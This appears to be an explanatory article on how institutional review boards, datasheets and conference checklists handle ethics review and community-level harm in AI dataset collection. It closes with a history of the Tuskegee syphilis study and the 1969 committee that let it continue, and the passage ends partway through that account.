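# Institutional Review Boards and Harm to Communities in AI Dataset Collection

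## What a review board checks and what its decisions mean

An institutional review board (IRB), called an ethics committee in many countries, is a committee, usually at a university or hospital, that reviews research on people before it starts. Researchers who gather photographs, voice recordings, medical records or online posts to train AI systems sometimes submit their plans to an IRB, and the finished dataset's documentation then includes a short statement, often just "IRB approved". This may mean that a full committee debated the project and demanded changes, or that one administrator read a short form and concluded that the rules did not apply. Either way, the statement doesn't show whether anyone considered the communities that the people in the data belong to. To interpret it, readers need to know which questions US law requires a board to answer and which it puts outside the board's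 job.

### When the law requires review

The US government built its review system in the 1970s, after the press exposed the Tuskegee syphilis study. The central text today is the Common Rule (45 CFR 46, Subpart A), the federal rule on research with people. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and 15 other departments and agencies adopted it in 1991 and revised it heavily in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026).

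The rule applies mainly to research with federal funding. A university laboratory with a grant from the National Institutes of Health must comply with it, but a company that builds a face dataset with its own money does not have to. Many universities have a policy of putting all their research on people through the same process, whoever funds it. The rule also covers research abroad that a US agency supports, though the head of the agency may accept the foreign country's procedures if they protect people at least as well. Local law governs other research abroad, and *Ethical use of big data for healthy communities and a strong nation* notes that some countries do not always require a board. "Ethics committee approval" for a dataset from outside the United States may therefore involve quite different tests from the ones below.

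A board needs at least five members. At least one must work mainly in science, at least one must work mainly outside it, and at least one must have no other tie to the institution. The rule also calls for diversity of race, gender and cultural background, and for sensitivity to "community attitudes", but it does not reserve a seat for anyone from the community under study. When several US institutions share a federally supported project, a single board normally reviews the work for all of them, so a dataset with authors at five universities may have been reviewed at only one.

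### The tests, applied to a dataset

The rule, *Protection of Human Subjects* in the eCFR, applies in a series of steps, and a project that stops at an early step never reaches the point where anyone weighs its risks.

A review board first checks whether the work is research, which the rule defines as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The definition excludes journalism and scholarship about specific individuals, public health surveillance, data collection by or for criminal justice agencies for investigations, and authorized national security operations. Some people argue that gathering data only to train or check an algorithm is not research either. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), a group of outside advisers to the health department on research ethics, accepted that argument in *IRB Considerations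 on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) only for an algorithm that nobody will ever apply beyond the original data. It compared building a tool for a wider population to developing a diagnostic test and wanted the same degree of oversight.

The rule defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher either obtains information by intervening or interacting with the person, or handles identifiable private information, which includes generating it from other data. Recording volunteers in a studio is interaction, so those volunteers are human subjects. Researchers build most large AI datasets by downloading existing material, without contacting anyone. That work involves human subjects only if the information is both private and identifiable.

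Information is private if it concerns behavior in a setting where a person can reasonably expect not to be observed or recorded, or if the person gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect that it won't be made public, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the researcher knows whose it is or can readily find out. This test depends mainly on the researcher's own ability to identify the person, and much less on what a stranger with better software might learn from a published copy. According to the Congressional Research Service, a genome sequence without a name or address is not identifiable under the current interpretation, and research that uses only such material falls outside the rule. The 2017 revision required the agencies to reexamine the meaning of "identifiable" within a year and at least every four years after that. In October 2022, SACHRP said the reexamination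 was overdue.

Information that is both private and identifiable may still qualify for an exemption. Exempt research is research on people that the Common Rule frees from most of its requirements, and the exemption that matters most for AI is 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4), on secondary use, meaning the use of data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for. Any one of four conditions is enough:

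- The information is publicly available.
- The researcher records it so that nobody can readily tell whose it is, does not contact the people and does not try to re-identify them.
- The information is health data whose use already falls under the federal medical privacy rule, HIPAA.
- A federal agency is reusing, under federal privacy law, information that the government gathered for purposes other than research.

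Unlike some other exemptions, the one for publicly available data does not require a board to carry out a limited review of privacy safeguards. Institutions also have to decide for themselves what "publicly available" covers. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Research Using Publicly Available Data* (2022) counts data that anyone can reach without special permission, and excludes social media posts that their owner has marked private, data behind access restrictions and data under copyright. The copyright exclusion could rule out much of the web if reviewers applied it strictly.

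The board reviews only projects that meet all these conditions, and the level of risk largely determines how much attention each one gets. Risk is minimal when the expected harm is no more likely or serious than what people ordinarily face in everyday life or in routine medical and psychological examinations. If a minimal-risk project also falls into a category on a federal list, the chair or one experienced member can review it alone, which is called expedited review. SACHRP expected most AI studies that got this far to count as minimal risk, reasoning that collecting and using data has become part of everyday life. That reasoning is somewhat circular, because the more data companies collect from people, the safer further collection looks by comparison.

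The last question is consent. Researchers must normally obtain it, but a board can waive it after finding that:

- the risk is minimal;
- the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver;
- the research could not practicably use the data in a form that hides identities;
- the waiver will not adversely affect people's rights and welfare;
- the researchers will give people relevant information afterwards, where appropriate.

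SACHRP thought it "very likely" that AI research would qualify for a waiver of consent. However, a board cannot waive consent for the data of anyone who has already refused a request for broad consent, which is a general permission to store and reuse their identifiable data.

### Four outcomes

A review outcome is a decision by a review board or an office acting for it. The four outcomes involve very different amounts of scrutiny.

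| Review outcome | What it means | What somebody examined | What nobody had to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not human-subjects research | The work is not research under the rule, or involves no human subject | The project description, against the definitions | Risk, consent, privacy, choice of people |
| Exempt | The work is research on people but fits an exempt category | Whether the category fits | For secondary use: risk, consent, choice of people |
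| Approved, with or without conditions | The research may go ahead at the institution within the limits the board sets | Risk to subjects, benefits, consent or its waiver, choice of people, privacy | Long-range effects of using the results |
| Refused | The full board found that the plan did not meet the criteria | The same criteria as for approval | The same as for approval |

The rule does not specify who makes the first two decisions, and on many campuses a member of the board's staff makes them without a board meeting. A researcher with a letter reporting one of these decisions may still write "IRB approved" in a paper, although the board did not approve the study.

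To approve a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimized the risks to subjects, that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits, and that the selection of subjects is equitable. It must also find that the researchers will seek and document consent, or that a waiver is proper, and that the plan protects privacy and confidentiality where appropriate. The study must include additional safeguards for subjects who are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, such as children or prisoners. Approval can come from a full board or an expedited reviewer. A full board votes at a meeting and needs a majority of the members present to approve a study. An expedited reviewer applies the same criteria alone and can approve the research or require changes. Only the full board can refuse approval, and it must give its reasons in writing.

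The board approves a research plan at an institution; it does not certify the resulting dataset. Researchers must report proposed changes to the board, which can suspend a project that breaks its terms or causes unexpected serious harm. Yearly follow-up, however, is no longer the default for expedited studies, or for any study that has reached data analysis. If other groups download the files, their use is a new project that must be assessed separately, and a copy without names often won't need full review. The board must keep minutes, votes and correspondence for at least three years after the research ends. Federal officials have a right to inspect these records, but the rule gives the public no such right, so outside readers usually depend on what the researchers choose to disclose.

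### The long-range-effects rule and group harm

The long-range-effects rule, a short clause in the approval criteria, is important for AI datasets. Under 46.111(a)(2), a board weighing risks against benefits "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, as "among those research risks that fall within the purview of ...".

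The clause tells boards not to weigh harm that arises when somebody puts the findings to use. Boards should still weigh harm from the research itself, even after collection ends, such as the exposure of patients when a file of their medical records is stolen. In AI research the finding is often a working tool, and the data is collected so that the tool can be used, so the clause excludes most of what a worried community would want to discuss. Ethicists have long disagreed about whether boards should weigh such harm.

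The paragraph that contains this clause also lets the board count "the importance of the knowledge that may reasonably be expected to result" in a study's favor. SACHRP pointed out that this is unbalanced, because research may benefit or harm society as a whole, but a board can weigh only the benefits.

Much of the harm left out in this way is group harm, which people suffer because they belong to a group that was studied, whether or not their own data were used. *An Ethics Framework for Big Data in Health and Research* describes it as possible harm to a community's collective interests from the use and misuse of big data. Group harm can include stigma, discrimination or lost political standing, and *Historical Perspectives on Ethical and Regulatory Aspects of Human Participants Research* warns that it can be hard to measure, predict and reverse. Consent does little to prevent it. Ryan Spellecy,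 a bioethicist at the Medical College of Wisconsin, explained in an article by Stacey Kusterbeck that individuals may agree to the use of their data, but the effects reach every member of the group, including those who never agreed. For example, a program trained to recognize a minority from the faces of 5,000 of its members can also be used on the rest of the group.

The Common Rule does not readily cover people who are harmed by a dataset but whose information is not in it. It defines a human subject as an individual whose information the researcher handles, and its risk test concerns risks to subjects. SACHRP predicted that most boards would read the clause on long-range effects as barring protection against group harms from profiling or from reinforcing existing bias, though a bolder board might read it more narrowly. If a dataset is screened out at an earlier step, nobody applies the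 clause, so its interpretation makes no difference.

### A worked example: 100,000 profile photographs

Suppose a university team with a federal grant downloads 100,000 publicly available profile photographs from a social network. The team wants to train a classifier that guesses a person's ethnic group from their face.

The work is research because the team plans to publish and to run the classifier on new faces. Most of the people in the photographs are living, though some may have died and the team cannot tell which. The team has no contact with them, so they are human subjects only if the photographs are identifiable private information. SACHRP considered almost exactly this case, images of faces scraped from websites, and concluded that the drafters had not meant reviewers to decide separately whether information is "about" a person. That conclusion addresses the possible objection that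 the pictures are not "about" anyone because the team is studying faces in general.

Many reviewers would decide that the pictures are not private and look no further, because the owners put them where anyone can see them and can hardly expect that nobody will look. The reviewers would classify the project as "not human-subjects research" and send the team a short letter.

A more cautious reviewer might reason that people post profile pictures for a specific purpose, to help acquaintances find them, and that the username beside each picture makes it identifiable. By that reasoning the research involves human subjects, but the reviewer would still find it "exempt" under the secondary-use exemption because the pictures are publicly available.

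A strict reader at an institution that follows the Johns Hopkins guidance might decide that the photographs are not publicly available, because photographs are usually copyrighted and the guidance does not count copyrighted data as publicly available. The team could then delete the usernames and rely on the condition about unidentifiable records. A face without a name is identifiable if the researcher could readily put a name to it, which face-search tools have made easier. If the reviewer decides that the faces are identifiable, the project goes to the board, where one experienced member would probably handle it as minimal-risk research on material collected for other purposes. That member would probably waive consent, because writing to 100,000 strangers is impracticable and the team cannot do the research without the faces. The member might also ask which profiles the team selected and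 why, and require encrypted storage, so the project would be "approved with conditions".

The same pictures and classifier have now produced three different outcomes. None of them required anyone to ask what happens when a police force, an employer or a landlord uses the classifier to sort people by ethnicity, including people who never had a profile on that network. A company that did the same work with its own money could skip the review without breaking the Common Rule.

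### "Compliant but not necessarily adequately protective"

SACHRP likewise found, in text it approved on October 19, 2022, that much AI research was "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of participants' rights and welfare. The committee complained that the government wrote the exemptions before big data and AI were common, and that AI researchers now use them for work the drafters never had in mind. It did not accuse researchers of evading the rule or consider the exemptions necessarily wrong.

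Several of the committee's reasons concern whether people can choose what they share. People might post less on social media if they knew how else their posts would be used, and patients have to give information to receive care. Removing names protects people less than it used to, because someone who combines several datasets may be able to identify a person whom no single dataset identifies. The committee also worried about what it called "virtual subjects". If a program can infer sensitive facts about a person from patterns in data, researchers can in effect study that person without handling anything the rule counts as identifiable.

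The committee doubted that individual institutions could fix this, because separate local policies would benefit better-protected people at the expense of others, and many of the harms reach far beyond one university. It asked the Secretary of HHS to revisit identifiability, define public and private information with more nuance, and set up forums on how to protect the interests of groups that AI research predictably affects. It also wanted HHS to weigh benefits and harms to groups when deciding which AI projects to fund, a stage where the long-range-effects rule does not apply.

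The finding is credible because it came from the department's own advisers, who were well placed to know how boards behave. However, it rests on the wording of the rule and on experience, and the committee gave no count of AI studies that had passed review and then hurt someone. *Ethics review of big data research* supports the finding with a different argument. It explains that ethics committees developed around publicly funded biomedical studies, while big data projects cross institutions, mix sources and often involve companies, so many fall outside any committee's remit.

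### The rule in 2026

The text of these rules has changed very little. The version of the regulation in force on June 4, 2026 contained the same secondary-use exemption and the same long-range-effects rule. In an April 10, 2026 brief, the Congressional Research Service still listed as open questions whether the rule sufficiently protects people whose identifiable information is used in AI development, and whether its definition of identifiability still protects privacy now that AI makes re-identification easier.

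HHS plans to change the Common Rule, though hardly in the direction its advisers recommended. Its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* lists an update among its deregulatory actions, with changes such as "expanding exemptions for certain low-risk research activities." The White House budget office released the government-wide regulatory plan for 2026 on July 3, according to LeadingAge's *2026 Regulatory Plan and Unified Agenda Released* (2026). The proposed text of the Common Rule update had still not appeared on September 20, according to Gill's *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (2026). If HHS classes the reuse of online data as low-risk, even fewer AI datasets would come before a board. A separate HHS initiative from June 2026 aims to speed up clinical trials, partly by requiring a single board for more multi-site studies. It is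 mostly proposals and pilots, according to Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access* (2026), and it does not address scraped data.

The department has also lost much of its capacity to interpret the rule. HHS terminated SACHRP effective March 31, 2025. In *Undermining Federal Oversight of Research Ethics*, Steinbrook (2025) reported for the advocacy group Public Citizen that the Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees review boards, shrank that spring to about 10 staff members, compared with roughly 40 at full strength.

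## The ethics-review question in datasheets and conference checklists

Readers depend on a dataset's makers for information about its ethics review, and two kinds of form now include a question about it. One is the datasheet, in which the makers answer a standard list of questions about how they made the dataset and how others should use it. The other is the checklist that authors complete when they submit a paper to a large AI conference. A team can answer both ethics-review questions truthfully and still reveal very little.

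### How the question entered the datasheet

Datasheets come from the electronics industry, where manufacturers describe each component's characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that dataset makers do the same. The seven researchers, most of them at Microsoft Research, circulated a first draft in March 2018, spent about two years revising it, and published the final version in 2021.

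The May 2018 draft of "Datasheets for Datasets" included a section on the history of medical experiments, which described the Tuskegee syphilis study and the US radiation experiments and discussed who the researchers had chosen as subjects. The draft's list of questions had a separate part headed "Legal & Ethical Considerations", but none of the questions mentioned a review board.

By the version dated January 15, 2020, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) had cut this history to one paragraph on clinical trials. The paragraph mentioned "the gross mistreatment of non-consenting participants" but named the syphilis study only in the reference list. They had also removed the separate legal and ethical part and added a question to those on data collection: "Were any ethical review processes conducted (e.g., by an institutional review board)?" Dataset makers who answer yes are asked to describe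 the process, "including the outcomes", and link to any supporting documents. The final version keeps this question but omits the paragraph on clinical trials.

Gebru and colleagues attributed the restructuring to trials of the questions with product teams at two large US technology companies. The teams were more likely to answer legal and ethical questions when these were spread across the stages of making a dataset than when they were grouped under one heading. A review by lawyers also led the group to replace questions that asked directly about regulatory compliance with factual ones, so that nobody filling in a datasheet would have to make a legal judgment. The group gave no reason for dropping the medical history.

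The group also reworded its questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. But the ethics-review question still begins in yes-or-no form, so a respondent can write "IRB approved" and skip the rest.

### What the neighboring questions can reveal

Several other questions in the datasheet cover matters that a review outcome leaves out.

| Question in the datasheet | What the answer can reveal that a review outcome cannot |
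|---|---|
| Did the makers notify the people in the data, and in what words? | Whether people knew about the collection at all. A team with an exemption may never have contacted them. |
| Did the people consent, and to what exact language? | What they agreed to. "Approved" may mean that they signed a form or that the board waived consent. |
| Can they revoke their consent later, or for certain uses? | Whether there is a way out once the files are public |
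| Has anyone analyzed the potential impact of the dataset and its use on data subjects? | Effects of using the data, many of which the long-range-effects rule tells boards not to weigh |
| Could the contents or the way of collecting them lead to unfair treatment of individuals or groups? | Group harm, including harm to people who are not in the data |

Gebru and colleagues recommended interpreting "relates to people" broadly, so that any dataset containing text written by people would count. The Common Rule's definition of a human subject is much narrower. A team that scrapes forum posts and receives a letter classifying the project as "not human-subjects research" should therefore still answer the questions on notice, consent and impact. Often the honest answers will be that the team did not notify people, ask for their consent or analyze the impact on them, and those answers are more informative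 than the letter.

The impact question, however, covers effects on data subjects, the people whose data are in the dataset, but not on the rest of their community. Of the questions in the table, only the one on unfair treatment mentions groups, and it appears in a separate section of the datasheet, on uses. The makers also write all the answers themselves. Gebru and colleagues conceded in 2020 that makers cannot anticipate every use or misuse of a dataset, and that teams assembling data from websites often have no way to request consent.

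Some later templates go further. *Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)* (2023), a template for data from online platforms, has dataset makers state who reviewed the collection, whether any difficulties arose during the review, and how they dealt with them. This improves on reporting approval alone, because an approval letter doesn't show whether the board had concerns or sent the plan back. Makers also explain whether ethical concerns led them to leave anything out. *TEDI* (2025), a set of indicators for comparing dataset documentation, breaks consent into smaller questions, including whether people can withdraw after collection ends, whether the makers commit to a deadline for handling withdrawal requests, and whether the way of obtaining consent fits local cultural norms. The last of these matters most for communities that make decisions collectively, where a signature from each person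 may not be enough.

### The NeurIPS checklist item

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has authors attach a checklist to each paper. Authors answer each item with "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and add a short justification. In item 15, they state whether the paper describes "potential risks incurred by study participants", whether they disclosed those risks to the participants, and whether they obtained IRB approval "(or an equivalent approval/review based on the requirements of your country or institution)".

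A single "Yes" therefore covers three separate matters. Authors don't have to report the review outcome, so approval by a full board and a staff member's exemption letter can produce the same answer. Under the item's guidelines, "N/A" is only for papers that involve neither crowdsourcing nor research with human subjects, and local rules determine what "human subjects" means. Authors must leave the name of the institution that conducted the ethics review out of their initial submission if it would break anonymity, so the paper's reviewers often can't tell which institution gave the approval.

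Harm to groups is covered by a separate item on broader impacts, whose guidelines mention technologies that could make decisions that unfairly affect specific groups. An author can complete both items without considering whether the board that approved the data collection knew about those impacts.

Recent papers interpret the item differently. *Beyond Medical Diagnostics* (Trinh, Ding and colleagues, 2026) introduces SpatialMed, a benchmark of 31,253 questions about 2,375 CT scans from five existing sources. It tests how well AI models judge the size and position of organs and tumors. The team answered "N/A", explaining that it had collected no new patient data and that the scans were public, de-identified and released under their original approvals. This follows the guidelines, and a US review board would probably reach a similar conclusion. But the justification does not name the boards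 or mention any conditions they set. Readers have to check each source to learn what the patients agreed to. Questions about the size of a kidney are unlikely to hurt a community, but a team could give the same justification for a dataset that might.

Quoting a source dataset's ethics approval is not new, and it can mislead when a collection has mixed sources. *MultiBench* (2021) combines existing datasets, and its datasheet answers the ethics-review question by quoting the approval of one of them, the hospital dataset MIMIC, from boards at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The datasheet acknowledges elsewhere that other parts of the collection also relate to people and consist of YouTube videos. The MIMIC approval does not cover those videos, but a hurried reader could easily think it covers the whole collection. Other dataset makers report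 a decision that no review was necessary, as LAION-5B's did for their collection of links to billions of web images.

In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) answered "Yes" to the ethics-review question based on an internal review. Their dataset contains 164 hours of robots working beside about ten full-time employees of their own institution. Three reviewers signed a record covering six categories of risk: physical safety, discomfort, hygiene, exposure of identifiable data, coercion and data security. One reviewer was the principal investigator who had submitted the project, another came from senior leadership outside the data-collection team, and the third reviewed data security. The team called this an equivalent approval under its institution's requirements.

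A US board could not work this way, because it needs an outside member and its members may not review their own projects. All six categories also concern the people on film, and none covers the effects of using the data. Although this is the least independent of these reviews, it is the easiest to evaluate because the paper explains it much better than most. The paper describes who the reviewers were and what they considered. It also reports that employees signed a form explaining that anyone could redistribute the recordings, and that the team blurred their faces although the form did not require it. The team will remove a person's recordings within fourteen business days of a request but cannot recall copies already downloaded.

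### How often researchers report any review

Many papers do not mention review at all. In *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature*, Santy, Rani and Choudhury (2021) measured how many do in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They searched papers from the field's main conferences, journals and workshops for phrases such as "review board", "ethics committee" and "consent form", and found 210 published up to 2019, which they checked by hand. They judged that about 94% of these had obtained approval, but that count is somewhat generous because 29 of the 210 mentioned only a consent form.

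Even so, fewer than 0.8% of all papers since 2006 had sought approval, and fewer than 1.3% since 2016. Between 2012 and 2020, excluding workshops and one conference on language resources, 47 of 5,368 papers from the United States mentioned review, compared with 2 of 2,350 from China. Among papers written entirely in industry, 1 of 841 did.

The researchers then looked at what the review had covered in 58 papers, leaving out workshops. Some papers fell into more than one category.

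| What the review covered | Papers (of 58) |
|---|---|
| Collecting data, often directly from people | 24 |
| Annotating data | 20 |
| Studies with users | 12 |
| Scraping data from websites or social media | 7 |
| Reusing an existing dataset | 1 |
| A whole system | 1 |

Ethics review was rarest for whole systems and reused data, and also uncommon for scraping. People whose data researchers scrape or reuse are the least likely to know about it. Santy and colleagues called reusing people's data without their consent potentially dangerous.

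These figures do not measure misconduct, because many NLP papers collect no data from people and US rules let much scraping and reuse go ahead without board review. Some teams may also have obtained approval without mentioning it, although Santy and colleagues thought this highly unlikely from their own experience. Papers that probably did involve new data allow a fairer comparison. At the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), 1 of 42 papers in the track for new resources and evaluation had obtained approval. In 2019 and 2020, about 35% of papers at the human-computer interaction conference CHI mentioned review, compared with fewer than 2.5% at the computer-vision conference CVPR and fewer than 0.35% at the speech conference Interspeech.

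The counts end in 2020, just before the ACL introduced impact statements with clauses on review, so the rate today is probably higher. A more recent review, *From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026), looks at documentation as a whole. It covers 59 publications on tools for documenting datasets and cites audits of datasets presented at NeurIPS and of the cards that describe datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The audits found that the quality of documentation varied greatly. Most datasets lacked a completed card, though the popular ones usually had one. In the documentation that existed, the fields on social and ethical matters were empty or much thinner than the technical ones.

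The tools themselves may be part of the problem. Of the 51 tools in the review, 30 came with no mention of involving stakeholders, such as users or policymakers, in the design, and only two incorporated stakeholders' feedback. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues also found that the tools put the work on individuals, who often have no ethics training and may need records that somebody else in the institution holds. For example, the person answering a datasheet's ethics-review question may be a graduate student who joined after the approval and has never seen the letter. One tool offered a concrete link to the review-board system, which would help, but most left such connections for future work.

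### Why authors cannot leave the question to the board

After a business meeting at a 2021 NLP conference, several researchers argued that the ACL's own ethics review was superfluous because US review boards already covered every relevant issue. Rogers, Baldwin and Leins (2021) disagreed in *'Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?'*. They encouraged researchers to use their boards, but pointed out that boards mainly help to plan projects. People who later want to reuse the data also need to know the reasoning, which boards do not pass on.

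They gave several reasons for the community to set minimum expectations of its own:

- Researchers disagree about when they need review, and the figures from Santy and colleagues suggest that few seek it.
- Laws and institutions differ so much that, in the worst case, an institution could allow research that disregarded privacy or human rights, and the ACL would have no basis for refusing to publish it.
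- Some boards lack the expertise to judge legal compliance, and readers rarely know what a particular committee examines.
- Authors and conference reviewers will sometimes follow different rules. Authors should be able to defend their local rules, provided that these do not fall below the shared minimum.

Rogers and colleagues also noted that US boards are discouraged from considering the long-term impact of research. This seems their most important point, because it would hold even if every researcher applied for review and every board did its job perfectly. The low counts are weaker support, since they include much work that didn't require review.

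Rogers and colleagues proposed a voluntary checklist for papers. Authors either confirm that a board approved their collection protocol or give specific reasons why review does not apply, so a bare "N/A" is not enough. In separate items, they discuss possible harm from the limits of their collection method, especially to marginalized or vulnerable populations, and check that the license on the published data matches the terms on which they obtained it. Rogers and colleagues argued that anyone who had been through a thorough review would already have done this work. That is probably optimistic about group harm, which a thorough US review can leave out entirely. A conference also sees the paper only after the data exist, so it can refuse to publish but cannot stop the collection, as a board or the team itself could.

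### A worked example: one speech dataset, two answers

Suppose a team at a US university uses a federal grant to build a speech dataset in a minority language. About 60,000 people in the country speak it, mostly immigrants and their children. The team records 300 volunteers and adds 200 hours of call-in programs from a radio station's public archive. The team hopes the dataset will eventually help phones and hospital telephone lines recognize speech in the language.

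The team fills in the template from *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023), which keeps the ethics-review question and adds others for speech, such as whether interviewers consistently asked fair and neutral questions. The team first answers the ethics-review question with "IRB approved." A fuller answer about the same events might read as follows.

> In March 2025 the team submitted a plan to record 300 adult volunteers reading sentences and talking about everyday life. One experienced board member reviewed it alone, under the expedited category for voice recordings, and approved it on the condition that the team cut out names and addresses that speakers mentioned and translate the consent form. The team described the radio programs in a separate form. A member of the board's staff classified this part as exempt because the archive is publicly available.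 Nobody contacted the callers. Neither reviewer weighed what others might do with a system trained on the recordings, such as picking out speakers of the language on telephone calls or guessing which region their families came from. The team has not analyzed this either. In November 2025 the team added a label for each speaker's regional accent, at the request of another laboratory, but did not report the change to the board until February 2026. The board decided that the consent form, which mentioned only speech recognition, did not cover the labels, and told the team to ask the volunteers again. Of the 300, 241 agreed, and the team deleted the labels of the other 59. The dataset still has accent labels for the radio callers. The consent forms and all three decisions accompany the dataset.

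The short answer is true of the volunteers, but it leaves out the radio callers, who never had a chance to refuse. It also leaves out the change with the greatest potential for group harm, the accent labels. These let someone train a program that sorts callers by region of origin, and that program would work on any of the 60,000 speakers, whether or not the team had recorded them. The board acted on the labels only as a matter of the volunteers' consent.

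The fuller answer took perhaps an hour to write, assuming somebody had kept the letters. It is also embarrassing, since the team admits that it reported a change three months late and never studied the likely effects of its dataset. A team competing for publication has a reason to give a two-word answer instead, and neither the datasheet nor the NeurIPS checklist includes a penalty for doing so.

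The difference matters to people who download the files. A hospital developing a telephone service could use the volunteers' recordings and leave out the radio programs and accent labels. A company that wanted to screen callers by origin would learn that nobody had assessed that use and that 59 volunteers had not agreed to the accent labels it would need.

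## The Tuskegee syphilis study and the review that let it continue

The Tuskegee syphilis study, which the first datasheet draft described, did more than any other case to bring about the US review system. Doctors and officials discussed the study several times while it was running, and in 1969 a committee of experts considered ending it but chose to let it continue, though people often cite it as research that nobody reviewed.

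The US Public Health Service began the study in 1932 in Macon County, Alabama, with the help of the Tuskegee Institute, a Black college there. The Service wanted to record what untreated syphilis does to people. The study started with 600 Black men, 399 with syphilis and 201 without, according to *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline* by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which later took over the study. *An Opportunity of This Kind* (Reverby, 2022) puts the total recruited over the years at about 624. The researchers planned to finish in six months but continued for 40 years.

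### What the doctors told the men

The historian Allan Brandt (1978) used the doctors' own letters to show in *Racism and Research* that the men came forward only when the doctors offered treatment, so the doctors promised it. They told the men they had "bad blood" and gave most of them a mercury ointment that did not work. When the doctors needed spinal fluid, they sent the men a letter that described the spinal tap, a painful diagnostic test, as a last chance for special free treatment.

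The syphilis treatment available in 1932 was slow and toxic, but a leading textbook of the time estimated that it cut the risk of progression, relapse or death in latent syphilis from 25–30% to about 5%. The researchers worked to keep the men from getting it. In 1934 they asked local Black doctors not to treat the men, and in 1941 they gave the draft board a list of 256 men to leave out of the army's treatment program. Penicillin was becoming widely available by 1943, but the researchers did not offer that either.

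They wanted autopsies, because they considered clinical observation inconclusive. From 1935 the Milbank Memorial Fund, a New York foundation, paid toward burials so that families would consent. (The fund later commissioned Reverby's history of its part in the study.)

According to Brandt, at least 28 men, and possibly more than 100, died directly of syphilis. Some women also caught the disease from men in the study, and the government's health program for survivors has covered wives, widows and children since 1975.

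### Corrections to the popular version

Contrary to a well-known claim, the researchers did not infect the men in the study. Those with syphilis already had it when they were recruited, as the CDC explains in *About The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee*. Public Health Service researchers did deliberately infect people in Guatemala between 1946 and 1948, according to *Global Health Perspectives on Race in Research*. John Cutler, who led that work, also worked on the Tuskegee study, which may help explain the confusion.

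By 1952 almost 30% of the men with syphilis had received some penicillin, though only 7.5% had received what Brandt called adequate doses. Many got it by accident. Doctors gave Herman Shaw penicillin, for example, when he went to a hospital with pneumonia in the early 1950s. Reverby believes that Eunice Rivers, the Black nurse who kept in touch with the men throughout, steered some of them to treatment. James H. Jones, who wrote the standard history, *Bad Blood*, disagrees. Reverby adds that none of this changes what the Public Health Service intended.

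Some of the men may have known both that they had syphilis and that doctors were studying them. White (2020), in *More on the Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis*, pointed out that doctors across the country used "bad blood" to mean syphilis when they spoke to patients, whereas the CDC describes it as a local term for several ailments. White also cited certificates from 1958 that thanked the men for 25 years in a "medical research study". But the men received the certificates only after those 25 years, and the certificates did not mention that effective treatment existed or that doctors were withholding it.

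White insisted on accuracy because exaggerated accounts of the study deepen mistrust of medicine among Black Americans, and that mistrust can harm people by keeping them away from doctors.

### Three decades in the medical journals

The researchers reported the study openly to other doctors, publishing 13 articles on it between 1936 and 1973, mostly in journals of public health and venereal disease. A 1954 article concluded that untreated syphilis shortened the life expectancy of men aged 25 to 50 by about 17%. Its readers could see that the men had gone without treatment, but Reverby found that almost nobody objected. Later articles called the men "volunteers". Mead Jasperse and Kelly (2023), in *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events*, conclude from the open publication of the study that a rogue group of scientists cannot bear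 all the blame.

Some Black doctors also failed to object to the study. Paul Cornely, the first Black president of the American Public Health Association, taught it to medical students at Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington. He told an interviewer in 1989 that neither he nor his students had objected, and that he felt guilty because he had thought of himself as an activist.

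Officials also passed up chances to examine the study's ethics. According to minutes that Brandt quotes, somebody briefly raised the racial issue at a 1965 CDC meeting, and the group decided that it would not affect the study. A year later the Surgeon General issued guidelines on research ethics, but nobody applied them to the Tuskegee study, even though it was run by the Public Health Service, which the Surgeon General heads.

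### The committee of February 1969

Peter Buxtun, a junior employee who traced the contacts of venereal disease patients for the Public Health Service in San Francisco, learned of the study and complained about it for several years. In response, David Sencer, the director of the CDC, called a meeting on February 6, 1969, to decide whether to continue it.

Everyone at the meeting was a physician or a statistician except Clyde Kiser, a sociologist who attended for the Milbank Memorial Fund. Jones noted that nobody there was Black or had training in medical ethics, and that nobody mentioned the Public Health Service's own guidelines on human experiments. The officials responsible for the study supplied the facts. William Brown, whose division ran it, reported that autopsies had shown syphilis to be the primary cause of only seven deaths, though he admitted that many of the autopsies were unreliable.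 According to Reverby, death certificates in the men's files attribute 15 deaths to syphilis by that year.

The meeting lasted about three hours. Much of it concerned the danger of giving penicillin to men who had been ill for decades, since the drug can release toxins as it kills the bacteria. Sencer asked repeatedly whether treatment was now appropriate and worried about how the study would look without it. When he asked about the study's racial and political side, Kiser answered that nobody would start such a study now, because "the public conscience would not accept it." Somebody also said that the state required informed consent, but that the men had too little education for anyone to explain it to them. Kiser recorded this in a memo to the fund, apparently without seeing it as a reason to stop the study.

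One participant, Gene Stollerman, who chaired the department of medicine at the University of Tennessee, did speak for the men. He called the study a "hot potato", asked whether the men could sue, and urged the group to settle the matter as soon as possible. He also objected on moral grounds. In *Reservations About the Panel Report on Charge I*, a separate statement to the 1973 panel report, the Yale physician and ethicist Jay Katz cited a longer transcript in which one of the committee's five members repeatedly insisted on a moral obligation to treat the patients. Katz did not name the member, but Reverby identifies Stollerman as the only objector.

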